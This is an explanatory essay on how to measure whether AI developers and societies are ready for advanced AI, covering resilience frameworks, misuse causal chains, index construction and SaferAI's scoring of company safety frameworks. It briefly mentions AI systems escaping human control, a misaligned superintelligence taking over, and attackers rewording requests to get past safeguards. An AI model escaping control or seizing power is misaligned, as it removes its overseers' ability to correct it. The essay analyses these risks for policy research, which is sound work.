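# Measuring whether AI developers and societies are ready for advanced AI

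## What it means for a developer and for a society to be ready

Readiness for advanced AI is the capacity to build, release and live with highly capable AI systems without unacceptable harm. "Advanced AI" means general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability, and the more capable ones that researchers expect to follow. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train these systems, need this capacity. So do the societies that have to live with the systems, whoever built them.

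The distinction became widely known when Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior advisor for AGI readiness, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years at the company. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work. Fortune (2024) reported that the team Brundage led worked on policies to help both the company and society prepare for it. OpenAI closed the team at the same time, moving its economists under the company's chief economist and its other members to various teams.

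In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage distinguished OpenAI's readiness to steward increasingly powerful AI capabilities from the world's readiness to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI and its rivals. Brundage used "ready for AGI" as shorthand for readiness to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". By that definition, Brundage wrote, "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and neither is the world. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

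The verdict deserves some weight because it came from someone who had told the company's executives and board where the gaps were. But the post contains no scores and no list of the gaps, so outsiders can't check or update the verdict. The definition also combines several things that have to be measured separately. Companies do most of the developing and deploying, states do most of the governing, and "beneficially" means more than "without harm". Developer readiness is a company's capacity to build, test, secure, release and, if necessary, stop a system of a given capability without unacceptable harm. Societal readiness is the capacity of a country or other community to prevent, absorb, recover from and adapt to the effects of AI of a given capability.

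Brundage treated whether OpenAI and the rest of the world are on course to become ready by the time it matters as a separate question. Suppose capability lay on a single scale. Let *C*(*t*) be the capability of the best systems in use at time *t*, and *R*(*t*) the highest capability that a company or country could handle at that time. The company or country is ready at *t* if *R*(*t*) ≥ *C*(*t*), and on track for a future date *T* if *R*(*T*) will be at least *C*(*T*). Brundage's verdict compared *R* in 2024 with a system that nobody had yet built. A country could fail that comparison and still be on track, or it could be ready for every system in use but badly off track because *C* was rising faster than *R*.

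The second question is much harder. Brundage thought the answer depended on how safety and security culture develops inside companies, how regulation changes their incentives, and facts nobody yet knows about AI's capabilities and how hard it is to make AI safe. A score taken on one date, however good, can be used to answer only the first question.

### Ready for which capability

The phrase "of a given capability" matters in both definitions because readiness depends on which capability is being considered. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, similarly treat resilience as relational. A society is resilient to a particular threat, and the word means little unless that threat is specified. A capacity that stays the same can therefore become inadequate if the threat changes.

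*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that new cyber capabilities in AI models abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%. A water company whose staff can test and install 40 security fixes a month might keep up while its suppliers send about 40. If fixes rise in step with a 1000% increase in discoveries, the suppliers will send 440 and the backlog will grow by 400 each month. The company would then be unready for the new rate of discovery, even though its staff are as competent as before.

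A developer's safeguards can also become inadequate as its models become more capable. Security that keeps out criminal gangs is adequate for a model that only gangs would try to steal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and well-resourced attackers, and a more capable model gives such attackers more reason to try. Developers account for rising capability in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks. These frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which specified safeguards are required. In 2025, several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they tightened its safeguards as a precaution.

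A developer or society may be ready for one AI ability and not for another, so readiness is not preparation for a single event. Brundage called AGI an overloaded phrase that suggests a more binary picture than makes sense, and *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. That looks right for the economy as a whole but too strong for particular fields, given what happened to vulnerability discovery. A useful measurement therefore names the ability it concerns, such as finding software flaws or helping a novice make a pathogen. The notation above uses a single scale for convenience.

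The same model, with the same capabilities, can do very different damage in different places. For this reason, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing a model before release has limited power to predict risk, and proposes also assessing a society's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability means background conditions that make a society more likely to be harmed, such as poor population health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity means the resources and systems for responding to a shock and recovering just after it, such as emergency services, stockpiles of medicines and people who can rebuild a network. Adaptive capacity means the policies and investments that lower a risk over the medium and long term, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

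These categories overlap, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge. A weak health service, for example, is both a background condition and a lack of emergency capacity. They considered a cleaner definition of vulnerability, the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response at all, but dropped it as too hard to put into practice. Researchers also disagree about the broader term "resilience". Bengio and colleagues include resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to harm. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) mean only the capacity to adapt. They describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of identifying and assessing risks, doing the same for possible responses, then carrying out the responses and checking whether they worked. Two resilience scores for the same country may therefore measure different things.

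### How the two capacities differ

Bernardi and colleagues also explain most clearly where each party can act. They divide the route from an AI system to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write deceptive emails to particular employees of an arms manufacturer (use), breaks into the company's systems (initial harm) and sells the information there to a foreign state (impact).

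A developer can act mostly at the first two steps. It can decline to train a model with some ability, teach it to refuse certain requests, release it in stages, or offer it only through its own servers, where it can filter requests and cut off abusers. Society can act at the other three. The manufacturer can make its employees' contact details harder to find. It can train staff to spot such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files. It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that the thief's customer learns less. Bernardi and colleagues call these avoidance, defence and remedy. All three take the available AI as given, so they are useful against a model from any source.

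Far more people and institutions control societal readiness than developer readiness. A chief executive and a board can decide most of what a developer does, and Brundage observed that regulation does not determine much of that decision-making. No one is in charge of societal readiness, which depends on ministries, hospitals, banks, power companies and households. Bengio and colleagues argue that each of these tends to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are spread so widely. Societal readiness also depends partly on AI companies. Simons and colleagues point to businesses that deploy AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) without necessarily training the underlying models. Such a company raises society's vulnerability by spreading the product, but it can raise coping capacity by giving customers tools to notice a failure early, and adaptive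 capacity by restricting use in critical settings. Treating the company and society as separate is therefore a simplification, though a workable one.

The difference people mention most between developers and societies is speed, but speed depends as much on the kind of action as on who takes it. Both can be quick to stop something or carry out an existing plan. A developer can halt a training run in a day if its leaders choose to, and a government with a rehearsed plan can respond to a cyberattack within hours. Both are slow to build a capacity that does not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing developers' hardware supply chains, and the buildings that house the hardware, would likely take years. A country that wants to replace insecure software in its hospitals and waterworks may also need years, since every owner has separate budgets, suppliers and old equipment that must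 not stop working. Bernardi and colleagues recall that societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. Societies also have far more capacity to build than developers do.

Evidence about readiness is unevenly distributed, which limits what anyone can measure. The developer holds the test results, usage logs and security records. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor their systems, and no standard external audit exists. Evidence about societies is more often public, but it is scattered and out of date; Gandhi and colleagues struggled to find current figures even for Australia. Governments also hold classified intelligence about who might attack an AI company, which the company generally cannot see. Developers and governments therefore each lack some of the facts they would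 need to judge their own readiness.

Developers and societies also tend to fail in different ways. A developer's failure tends to be an event with a date, such as someone stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company releasing a system whose dangerous abilities its tests missed. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of weights. Companies that publish their weights on purpose, as many do, cannot take them back. A society's failure may be a power cut with an obvious cause, but often the harm builds up through more fraud, worse decisions, and jobs lost faster than people find new ones. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's part in such harms is often far more indirect and diffuse than tobacco's part in disease. A country could be failing for some time before anyone identified AI as the reason.

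Because of these differences, one party can be ready without the other. Even if a developer secures its model perfectly and the model refuses every criminal request, its ordinary lawful use could still displace workers faster than a country's welfare system can support them. Conversely, a careless company might lose control of a model that writes deceptive emails, and well-defended organisations could withstand most of them. Those defences would not protect against every threat, since good email habits do nothing to stop a new pathogen.

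A society also has to be ready for every developer's models, whereas a developer has to be ready only for its own. Some developers release models without safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues cite the French company Mistral, which has done this with some of its models so that users can test and refine their own moderation. When a model does have safeguards, a small team can cheaply remove them if it can download the weights. Falling costs also keep increasing the number of developers. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A careful developer's safeguards therefore give society roughly that long before a comparable ability is available in a model whose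 safeguards anyone competent can remove.

### Withstanding AI and adopting it

Governments often use "AI readiness" to mean adoption readiness, a country's capacity to use AI productively, which is what most national AI rankings measure. A country can be very ready in this sense and still have little capacity to withstand harm. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes such a mismatch in the United States, with AI rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure and adoption growing faster than the ability to safeguard against the risks.

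Confusing readiness to adopt AI with readiness for its risks leads to mistakes in measurement. Nobody can observe readiness directly, so researchers use indicators, which are observable things that stand in for it. They often combine several into a composite index, a single score made by putting the indicators on a common scale, weighting them and combining them. The same indicator can affect two indices in opposite ways. If a country provides a larger share of its public services online, its score for adoption should rise. But its score for readiness for cyberattacks should fall, because Gandhi and colleagues suggest national reliance on digital services as an indicator of *vulnerability*. Other indicators should raise both scores. For example, a large pool of programmers makes it easier to use AI and to repair systems after an attack.

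Any such score also needs a baseline for comparison, either a fixed target or the performance of others. Rankings compare countries only with each other, so the country ranked first in ability to withstand AI could still be unready.

The two capacities support each other to a degree. Casper and colleagues report that uncertainty about the reliability and security of AI agents has become a barrier to adoption, so a country that can contain failures may find it easier to use the technology. Conversely, Brundage suggested that beneficial applications could make society resilient to a higher level of AI being deployed or abused. Adoption can finance and equip defence, but only if someone spends part of the gains on it.

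### Where the effort should go

People who accept everything above still disagree about which capacity deserves more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad range of defences, of which alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is only one. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central.

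One of their reasons is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case neither aligning particular models nor keeping them out of the wrong hands will be enough on its own. They also hold that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. Two of them had set out the basis for this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI with electricity and the internet as a transformative technology that institutions can still absorb. If institutions set the pace, reforming them is a good use of effort. The argument is stronger for hospitals and courts than for crime, because the procedures that slow a hospital's use of a new model don't slow a fraudster who has downloaded it.

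Resilience may no longer be the *most* neglected defence, at least in funding. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited industry-linked funding commitments in the tens of millions of dollars. By September, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience in the age of AI". A commitment is not yet spending, and a label that broad could cover many things. For climate policy, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adapting to climate change and the rest to tackling its causes. A comparable figure for AI would do more than any pledge to settle whether resilience is the most neglected defence. The case for neglect is stronger for knowledge than for money, because Bengio and colleagues found current resilience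 efforts uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most of them work against AI risks.

The same finding also supports the opposing view, that developers' duties come first. On this view, society should not rely on untested defences when a company can decline to release the dangerous system. Casper and colleagues add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not suffice without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them. Brundage gives the economic reason, which is that private and societal interests diverge. Since companies cannot easily verify one another's safety, each assumes that its rivals will cut corners and feels pressure to do the same. Focusing on developers is also more practical, because frontier developers are few and depend on specialised chips that governments can count and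 control, whereas a society's defenders number in the millions.

Some also distrust the word "resilience". Simons and colleagues, who favour building resilience, acknowledge the objection that the term makes AI's arrival sound inevitable and shifts responsibility to people downstream, who must then "adjust". They note that technology companies have used it in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. Funding a resilience programme does not make a developer's own model safer, so it is a mistake to count the programme towards the developer's readiness.

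The two positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and colleagues keep alignment in their portfolio, and Casper and colleagues, while pressing for accountability, made societal resilience a fourth pillar of their agenda in 2026 because prevention alone was proving insufficient. In practice, they differ over how long a dangerous ability stays with the companies that first built it, and what a society could do in that time. Three to twelve months is long enough to fix many known software flaws, if the software's owners hear about them and have the staff, but probably too short to build a national stockpile of a new vaccine. Where society cannot prepare in time, it has to rely mostly on developers' duties for now, and it has to rely mostly on its own defences against the everyday frauds and intrusions that no single company can prevent.

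## Deciding what to measure and how to combine it

Before collecting data, anyone who wants to measure readiness needs to decide which capability and threat to consider, whose readiness to assess, by what date they must be ready, what to observe, and what to compare the results with. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Starting from whatever statistics a ministry or company already publishes is easier than making these decisions first, but it usually goes wrong.

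### The capability, the threat and the unit

What a model can do depends on who is running it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, bases the assessment on how the model is released. Assessors can judge a model kept on its developer's servers as it runs there, with its refusals and monitoring in place. If the developer publishes the weights, they should judge the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model by training it further. Few people can do such training, but if one professional team publishes its version, everyone else can download it.

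Tse and colleagues argue that the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the setting in which it runs together determine how much risk a release creates, while societal resilience determines how much risk a society can safely absorb. They recommend a single overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. That is reasonable for factors that interact, but two assessors could then disagree without being able to find out why. Writing down their views on each factor first would help them locate the disagreement.

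The unit assessed should be small enough to show the weakness that matters. If a country has 100 water companies, of which 90 score 80 for cyber defence and 10 score 10, the national average is a respectable 73, but an attacker would target the ten weak companies. Gandhi and colleagues assessed a whole country but note that their method could also be used for cities, regions or sectors.

Changing the unit of analysis usually means changing the indicators too. When Simons and colleagues adapted that method to companies, they had to drop items that don't apply to companies, such as population health. They also had to decide whether to measure a company's own resilience or its contribution to everyone else's. The two can conflict, as in their example of a tobacco company that does well through every recession.

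### From the capability to the harm

Bernardi and colleagues' five-step causal chain is a good way to turn a threat into a list of things to measure. They suggest fixing one use, harm or impact and working out the other steps from it. For instance, someone who starts from the harm of a break-in would list deceptive emails and disloyal employees among the routes to it, and data theft and damaged machinery among the consequences.

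Responses at the development and diffusion steps are called capability-modifying interventions. The adaptation interventions are avoidance, which acts on use; defence, which acts on initial harm; and remedy, which acts on impact.

States have already attacked infrastructure without AI, including by cutting off electricity in Ukrainian cities. The worry is that AI could give a small terrorist group the same ability, for example to attack the software that controls a region's water pumps.

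| Link | What happens | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in control software | Developer | Test for the ability; train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The group opens an account, or obtains the weights | Developer | Release in stages; filter requests; close accounts; guard the weights |
| Use | The group turns the model on a water company | Both | The developer reports suspicious users; the company keeps its pump controls off the internet; courts make punishment credible |
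| Initial harm | The attack succeeds and the pumps stop | Both | The developer gives defenders early use of the model; the company installs fixes and shares warnings |
| Impact | Homes and hospitals run out of water | Society | Staff run the pumps by hand; hospitals draw on reserves; engineers follow a rehearsed repair plan |

Where both a developer and society can act, the assessor has to avoid crediting the same work twice. If a developer lends its model to the water company, the loan belongs in the developer's score and the fixes the company installs belong in society's. Punishment comes after a crime, but Bernardi and colleagues count it as avoidance because its main purpose is to deter future crimes. They accept that one measure can act at several points and that people can draw the chain in different ways. An assessor therefore needs to draw it once and use that version for every company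 or country.

The developer's part of the chain becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed, according to Bernardi and colleagues. A government that wanted to control every model above that fixed level would have to supervise smaller and smaller organisations, and one day perhaps individuals. If it instead supervised only the most advanced models of the day, models with a given dangerous ability would fall outside the rules once the frontier had moved past that ability.

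Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls these fixed-capability targets and frontier targets. Helping a novice attack a power grid is a fixed capability, and Toner observes that what first requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned enough soil.

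One reply is that defenders can always use a newer model than the attackers have. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, and it probably will where the defender only has to run software. But a water company that cannot install the fixes it already has gains little from a model that finds more flaws. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that restricting access is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Restriction is still useful, since even a temporary one gives society time to prepare, but an assessor should record how long each developer safeguard is likely to matter.

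### When readiness has to be in place

Toner's name for the time between a frontier model first showing an ability and that ability becoming widely available is an "adaptation buffer". It gives society a deadline. Let *F* be the date on which a frontier model first has the ability, *L* the lag before people likely to misuse it can get it, and *D* the time needed to build the defence. Work on the defence then has to start by

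*F* + *L* − *D*.

Casper and colleagues estimate a lag of 3 to 12 months for open-weight models. With that lag, work on a defence that takes 24 months to build has to start 12 to 21 months before any model has the ability, so someone has to forecast *F*. To gain time, Toner favours both delaying the spread of the ability and forecasting it sooner.

The buffer is less dependable than the formula suggests. Toner concedes that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no lag. The argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control. It also fits lawful uses badly, because a developer that sells its newest model to every employer on the day of release gives workers no buffer. The developer itself has to be ready even earlier, because it has to secure the weights before they are worth stealing.

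In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a future in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress takes only a few years. They discuss a sceptic's view that society need only prepare for alignment now. On this view, misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would take over and nothing else would matter, while aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems better than people could today.

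They agree with the sceptic that some work is best left to future AI, such as the search for drug candidates, which an AI system will soon do much faster than people can. They also expect nanotechnology to arrive late enough that most preparation for it can wait. But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Nobody could then ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

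Other problems may arrive late, but the chance to deal with them expires early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways in which this can happen:

- Early rules can last. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- Some things take years however good the advice. Negotiating a treaty, training people and replacing office-holders are examples.
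- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but whoever wins will no longer have a reason to share.

They would also start early on anything that makes useful AI help available sooner or gets decision-makers to use it, such as collecting good data or changing the rules for how governments buy software.

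No measurements support this argument yet, and much depends on how far advanced AI could shorten the delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that it would not necessarily speed up treaties and new institutions dramatically. The argument can also be used too freely, since advocates of almost any programme can claim that it takes a long time. Still, it gives an assessor a practical way to choose what to measure. In the water example, AI may soon write most of the software fixes, so a shortage of programmers may matter less in two years than it does today. Operators who can run the pumps by hand, spare parts in a warehouse and a legal power to disconnect a network belong in a measurement now, because they all take time to arrange and a model cannot supply them on the day of the attack.

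### Inputs, processes and outcomes

Inputs are what an organisation or country has to work with, such as staff, budgets and laws. They are the easiest things to count and compare, but they can mislead because they may not be used for the purpose in question. For example, a country's 500 security specialists might all work for banks. The count may also be of a proxy rather than the input itself. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating the supply of security professionals from the number of users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but that number would include many people with no security experience.

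Processes are what people do to prepare, such as tests, audits and drills. A record of a drill is better evidence than a budget because it shows that somebody tried. But the organisation usually chose the date and difficulty, and counting drills rewards easy ones. A water company that finds ten faults in a hard exercise may be better prepared than one that finds none in an easy exercise. A published description of a process is weaker evidence than a record of it. Simons and colleagues, who worked from public documents, could not verify that a company did what it described. They also could not conclude that a measure was missing just because no document mentioned it.

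Outcomes, such as harm avoided or the time taken to recover, are closest to what people care about, but they depend on the attackers as well as the defenders. A country that records no successful attacks may have excellent defences, or it may have no enemies or be unable to detect attacks. Better detection can make its record look worse because more attacks are found. When serious attacks are rare, their underlying rate is also hard to estimate. If such attacks succeed at random at a steady rate, ten years without one is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of three a decade. Estimating harm avoided requires guessing how much harm there would otherwise have been.

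The OECD handbook requires the type of indicator to match the concept, and criticises indices that mix types carelessly. Its example is an index of innovation performance, which should count new products but not research spending, unless it expresses the products per unit of spending. Otherwise a country that spent twice as much for the same result would score higher. Readiness is a capacity to deal with something that has mostly not happened yet, so the best single kind of evidence is probably a process with a measured result, such as an unannounced drill that times how long a water company takes to restart its pumps. Inputs can then help explain the result, and real incidents can show whether the drill was realistic. That last check is often missing. For example, Simons and colleagues have not yet tested whether companies that do well on their indicators have fewer or milder incidents.

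### Putting indicators on one scale

Hours, dollars and numbers of staff cannot be added together, so an index builder first has to normalise them, or convert them to a common scale. If *x* is a country's value on some indicator, three common methods are:

- min-max: (*x* − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)
- standardisation: (*x* − average) / standard deviation
- distance to a reference: *x* / reference value

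The min-max method gives the worst country 0 and the best 1. Standardisation measures how many standard deviations a country is from the average, and lets extreme values count for more. If a lower value is better on an indicator, the builder reverses the scale.

The choice of method also determines the baseline. If three countries need 12, 24 and 72 hours to restart their pumps, they score 1, 0.8 and 0 on a reversed min-max scale. Adding a fourth country that needs 240 hours changes the first three scores to 1, 0.95 and 0.74. The third country now looks quite good, although it still needs 72 hours.

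A fixed target avoids this. If a town's tanks hold a day's supply, the target is 24 hours, and each country can score 24 divided by its own time in hours, up to a maximum of 1. The original three countries then score 1, 1 and 0.33 no matter which other countries are added. This is nearly always the better method for readiness, but someone has to justify the target, and for many capacities nobody has. When Gandhi and colleagues assessed Australia, they had no defined ideal and no comparable scores for other countries, so they could not easily tell whether its performance was adequate. Many of their sources were also themselves rankings.

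### Weighting and combining them

The simplest way to combine normalised indicators *I*₁, *I*₂ and so on is a weighted arithmetic mean, with weights *w* that add up to 1:

*w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + …

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the indicators instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

*I*₁^*w*₁ × *I*₂^*w*₂ × …

With two equally weighted indicators, that is the square root of their product. A third option is to ignore everything except the lowest score.

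Different ways of combining scores can put different countries first. If country A scores 90 for keeping intruders out and 30 for restoring service afterwards, while country B scores 60 and 55, then A ranks first by average score (60 against 57.5), but B ranks first by lowest score (55 against 30).

| Method | Country A | Country B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 57.5 | A |
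| Geometric mean | 52.0 | 57.4 | B |
| Minimum | 30 | 55 | B |

Under the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one indicator makes up for a point lost on any other. The geometric mean penalizes low scores more, so Country A would need about three extra points for keeping intruders out to offset the loss of one point for recovery. Under the minimum, no gain in keeping intruders out would offset that loss, because only the lowest score counts. The OECD handbook gives a more extreme example, in which one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Their arithmetic means are equal, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

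The right formula depends on what the indicators describe. An average is suitable when two areas do the same job, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. For example, a water company with few security staff may be safe if it has a good contractor. The lowest score is suitable when each part is useless without the others, as when a skilled repair crew has no spare parts. The geometric mean is a reasonable compromise for the many cases in between. Successive barriers need separate treatment, because the chance that an attack gets past all of them is a product of probabilities.

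The best way to combine scores also depends on the threat. Suppose the two scores were for the protection of the water and electricity networks. The average would be a fair summary if the threat were a storm, which could hit either network. But an attacker who can examine both will choose the weaker one, so the minimum would be much closer to the truth. An index builder can also set a floor, say 40 on every indicator, and calculate an average only for each country that clears it, which would exclude Country A.

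Some scaling methods do not work with a geometric mean. Standardised scores are negative for every country below average, and a geometric mean cannot include negative values. Min-max scaling gives the worst country on an indicator a zero, which makes its geometric mean zero even if it leads on every other indicator.

Weights cause as much trouble as formulas. The handbook describes all weights as value judgements, including the equal weights that most indices use. In an arithmetic mean, weights determine how much of a gain in one indicator makes up for a loss in another. Weighting indicators equally can also hide an imbalance between topics. For example, an index with three equally weighted indicators of staffing and one of recovery time gives staffing 75% of the total weight. Similar indicators may also count the same thing twice, though correlation alone does not prove it. In 2003 data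 on European businesses, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but the handbook leaves open whether the two indicators measured the same thing.

Builders of an index can set its weights by asking experts to divide 100 points among the indicators. This works for up to about a dozen indicators, but with more, the answers tend to become inconsistent. Different weighting methods can also produce different rankings from the same data. In the handbook's trial on an index of technological achievement, South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second when the weights came from comparing the indicators in pairs.

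Anyone publishing an index should therefore rerun it with other weights, formulas and normalisation methods, leave out each indicator in turn, and report the range of ranks that results. In the example, country A stays ahead of country B only if keeping intruders out has more than about 45% of the weight under the arithmetic mean, or about 60% under the geometric mean. A lead that disappears when a weight moves from 50% to 45% is too fragile to present as a main finding. An index whose ranks stay the same in all these tests can still measure the wrong thing.

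The OECD warns that people often misread composite indices when they can't see how the indices were built. The simplest protection is to print the separate scores beside the total. Country A's government would learn far more from its score of 30 for recovery than from its overall score of 60.

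## Scoring what developers promise and practise

Outsiders grade AI developers in two main ways. One is to score the safety frameworks that companies publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, did this for 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The other is to collect the available evidence about each company and ask experts for a grade. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, does this in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Both groups publish separate scores as well as totals, so readers can redo much of the arithmetic.

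### Scoring the documents

Around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, some AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed the 12 that had published one. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had made the same promise but not published a framework, so they have no score. Cohere, which ranked last, had therefore done more than several companies that are not in the ranking.

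The 65 criteria come from risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification is about how a company lists known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept, and how it turns that limit into thresholds.
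- Risk treatment is about the protections themselves, including security for the weights, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a model will not act against its developer's wishes.
- Risk governance is about who decides, who can object and who checks.

Under the most demanding criteria, a company must set thresholds in pairs, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, usually a model's performance on a dangerous task. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the protections work, such as the share of harmful requests that get past them. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its threshold too. If the company cannot get the controls to that level, it must stop development or release until it can.

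Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance a year that its model helps someone do more than $500 million of damage. It estimates that a model at the risk threshold, with no safeguards, would raise the chance to 20%. If that chance is proportional to the share of harmful requests that get through, the safeguards can let through at most 5% of them. A margin for error might lower the limit to 2%.

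The assumption of proportion matters a great deal. An attacker who tries 14 different wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, Stelling and colleagues want each pair of thresholds to be based on a model of how the harm would occur. The controls also have to be good enough for every AI model up to the next risk threshold, because a model just short of that threshold still runs under the weaker controls.

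### How a framework gets its score

Each criterion has a checklist, and the scorer chooses one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if its approach is exemplary. It gets a lower mark for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more reviewed all the marks for consistency. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published their reasoning and, where they had one, a quotation.

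Anthropic's 26% for risk identification shows how the marks add up. For known risks, it received 50% for covering the main ones and 25% for explaining what it left out, an average of 37.5%. It received 0% for seeking unknown risks and 28.5% for modelling how risks lead to harm. These three parts have weights of 40%, 20% and 40%, so the score is

0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4.

The zero reflects a scoring rule: Stelling and colleagues count only what a company commits to in its framework, so the open-ended searches for harmful behaviour that Anthropic described in a 2022 research paper don't count. A 2024 SaferAI rating had used all public documents. The team narrowed the scope because large companies publish more than small ones, and because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some real work.

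### What the frameworks contain

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, followed by Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The other seven scored between 8% (Cohere) and 18%, and the median for all twelve was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place partly reflects how well it followed SaferAI's advice.

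Low marks against the standards of nuclear power could mean that those standards are too demanding for such a young industry. To test this, the team calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it copied the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion. They call the result, 51%, the peer ceiling.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
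| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% | 11 |

The largest gap, in governance, and the smallest, in risk analysis, probably have different causes. Banks and airlines have had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors for decades, and a few AI companies have already adopted some of these, so most of the others could improve their governance by doing the same. No company does well at risk analysis, which suggests that the methods do not exist yet and that a company would have to do research to improve.

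The peer ceiling is probably a generous estimate of what one company could achieve. It takes the highest of 12 marks on every criterion, so any mark that was too high is likely to end up in it. Of the 65 best marks, 24 also belong to companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a lot without having to act on those promises soon.

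No company has a complete set of paired thresholds with numbers, and the first gap is in the limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But Stelling and colleagues found no statement of how probable such harm must be for OpenAI to consider the risk unacceptable. xAI uses a lower figure, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, and also gives no probability. Without one, nobody outside either company can do the calculation in the example above.

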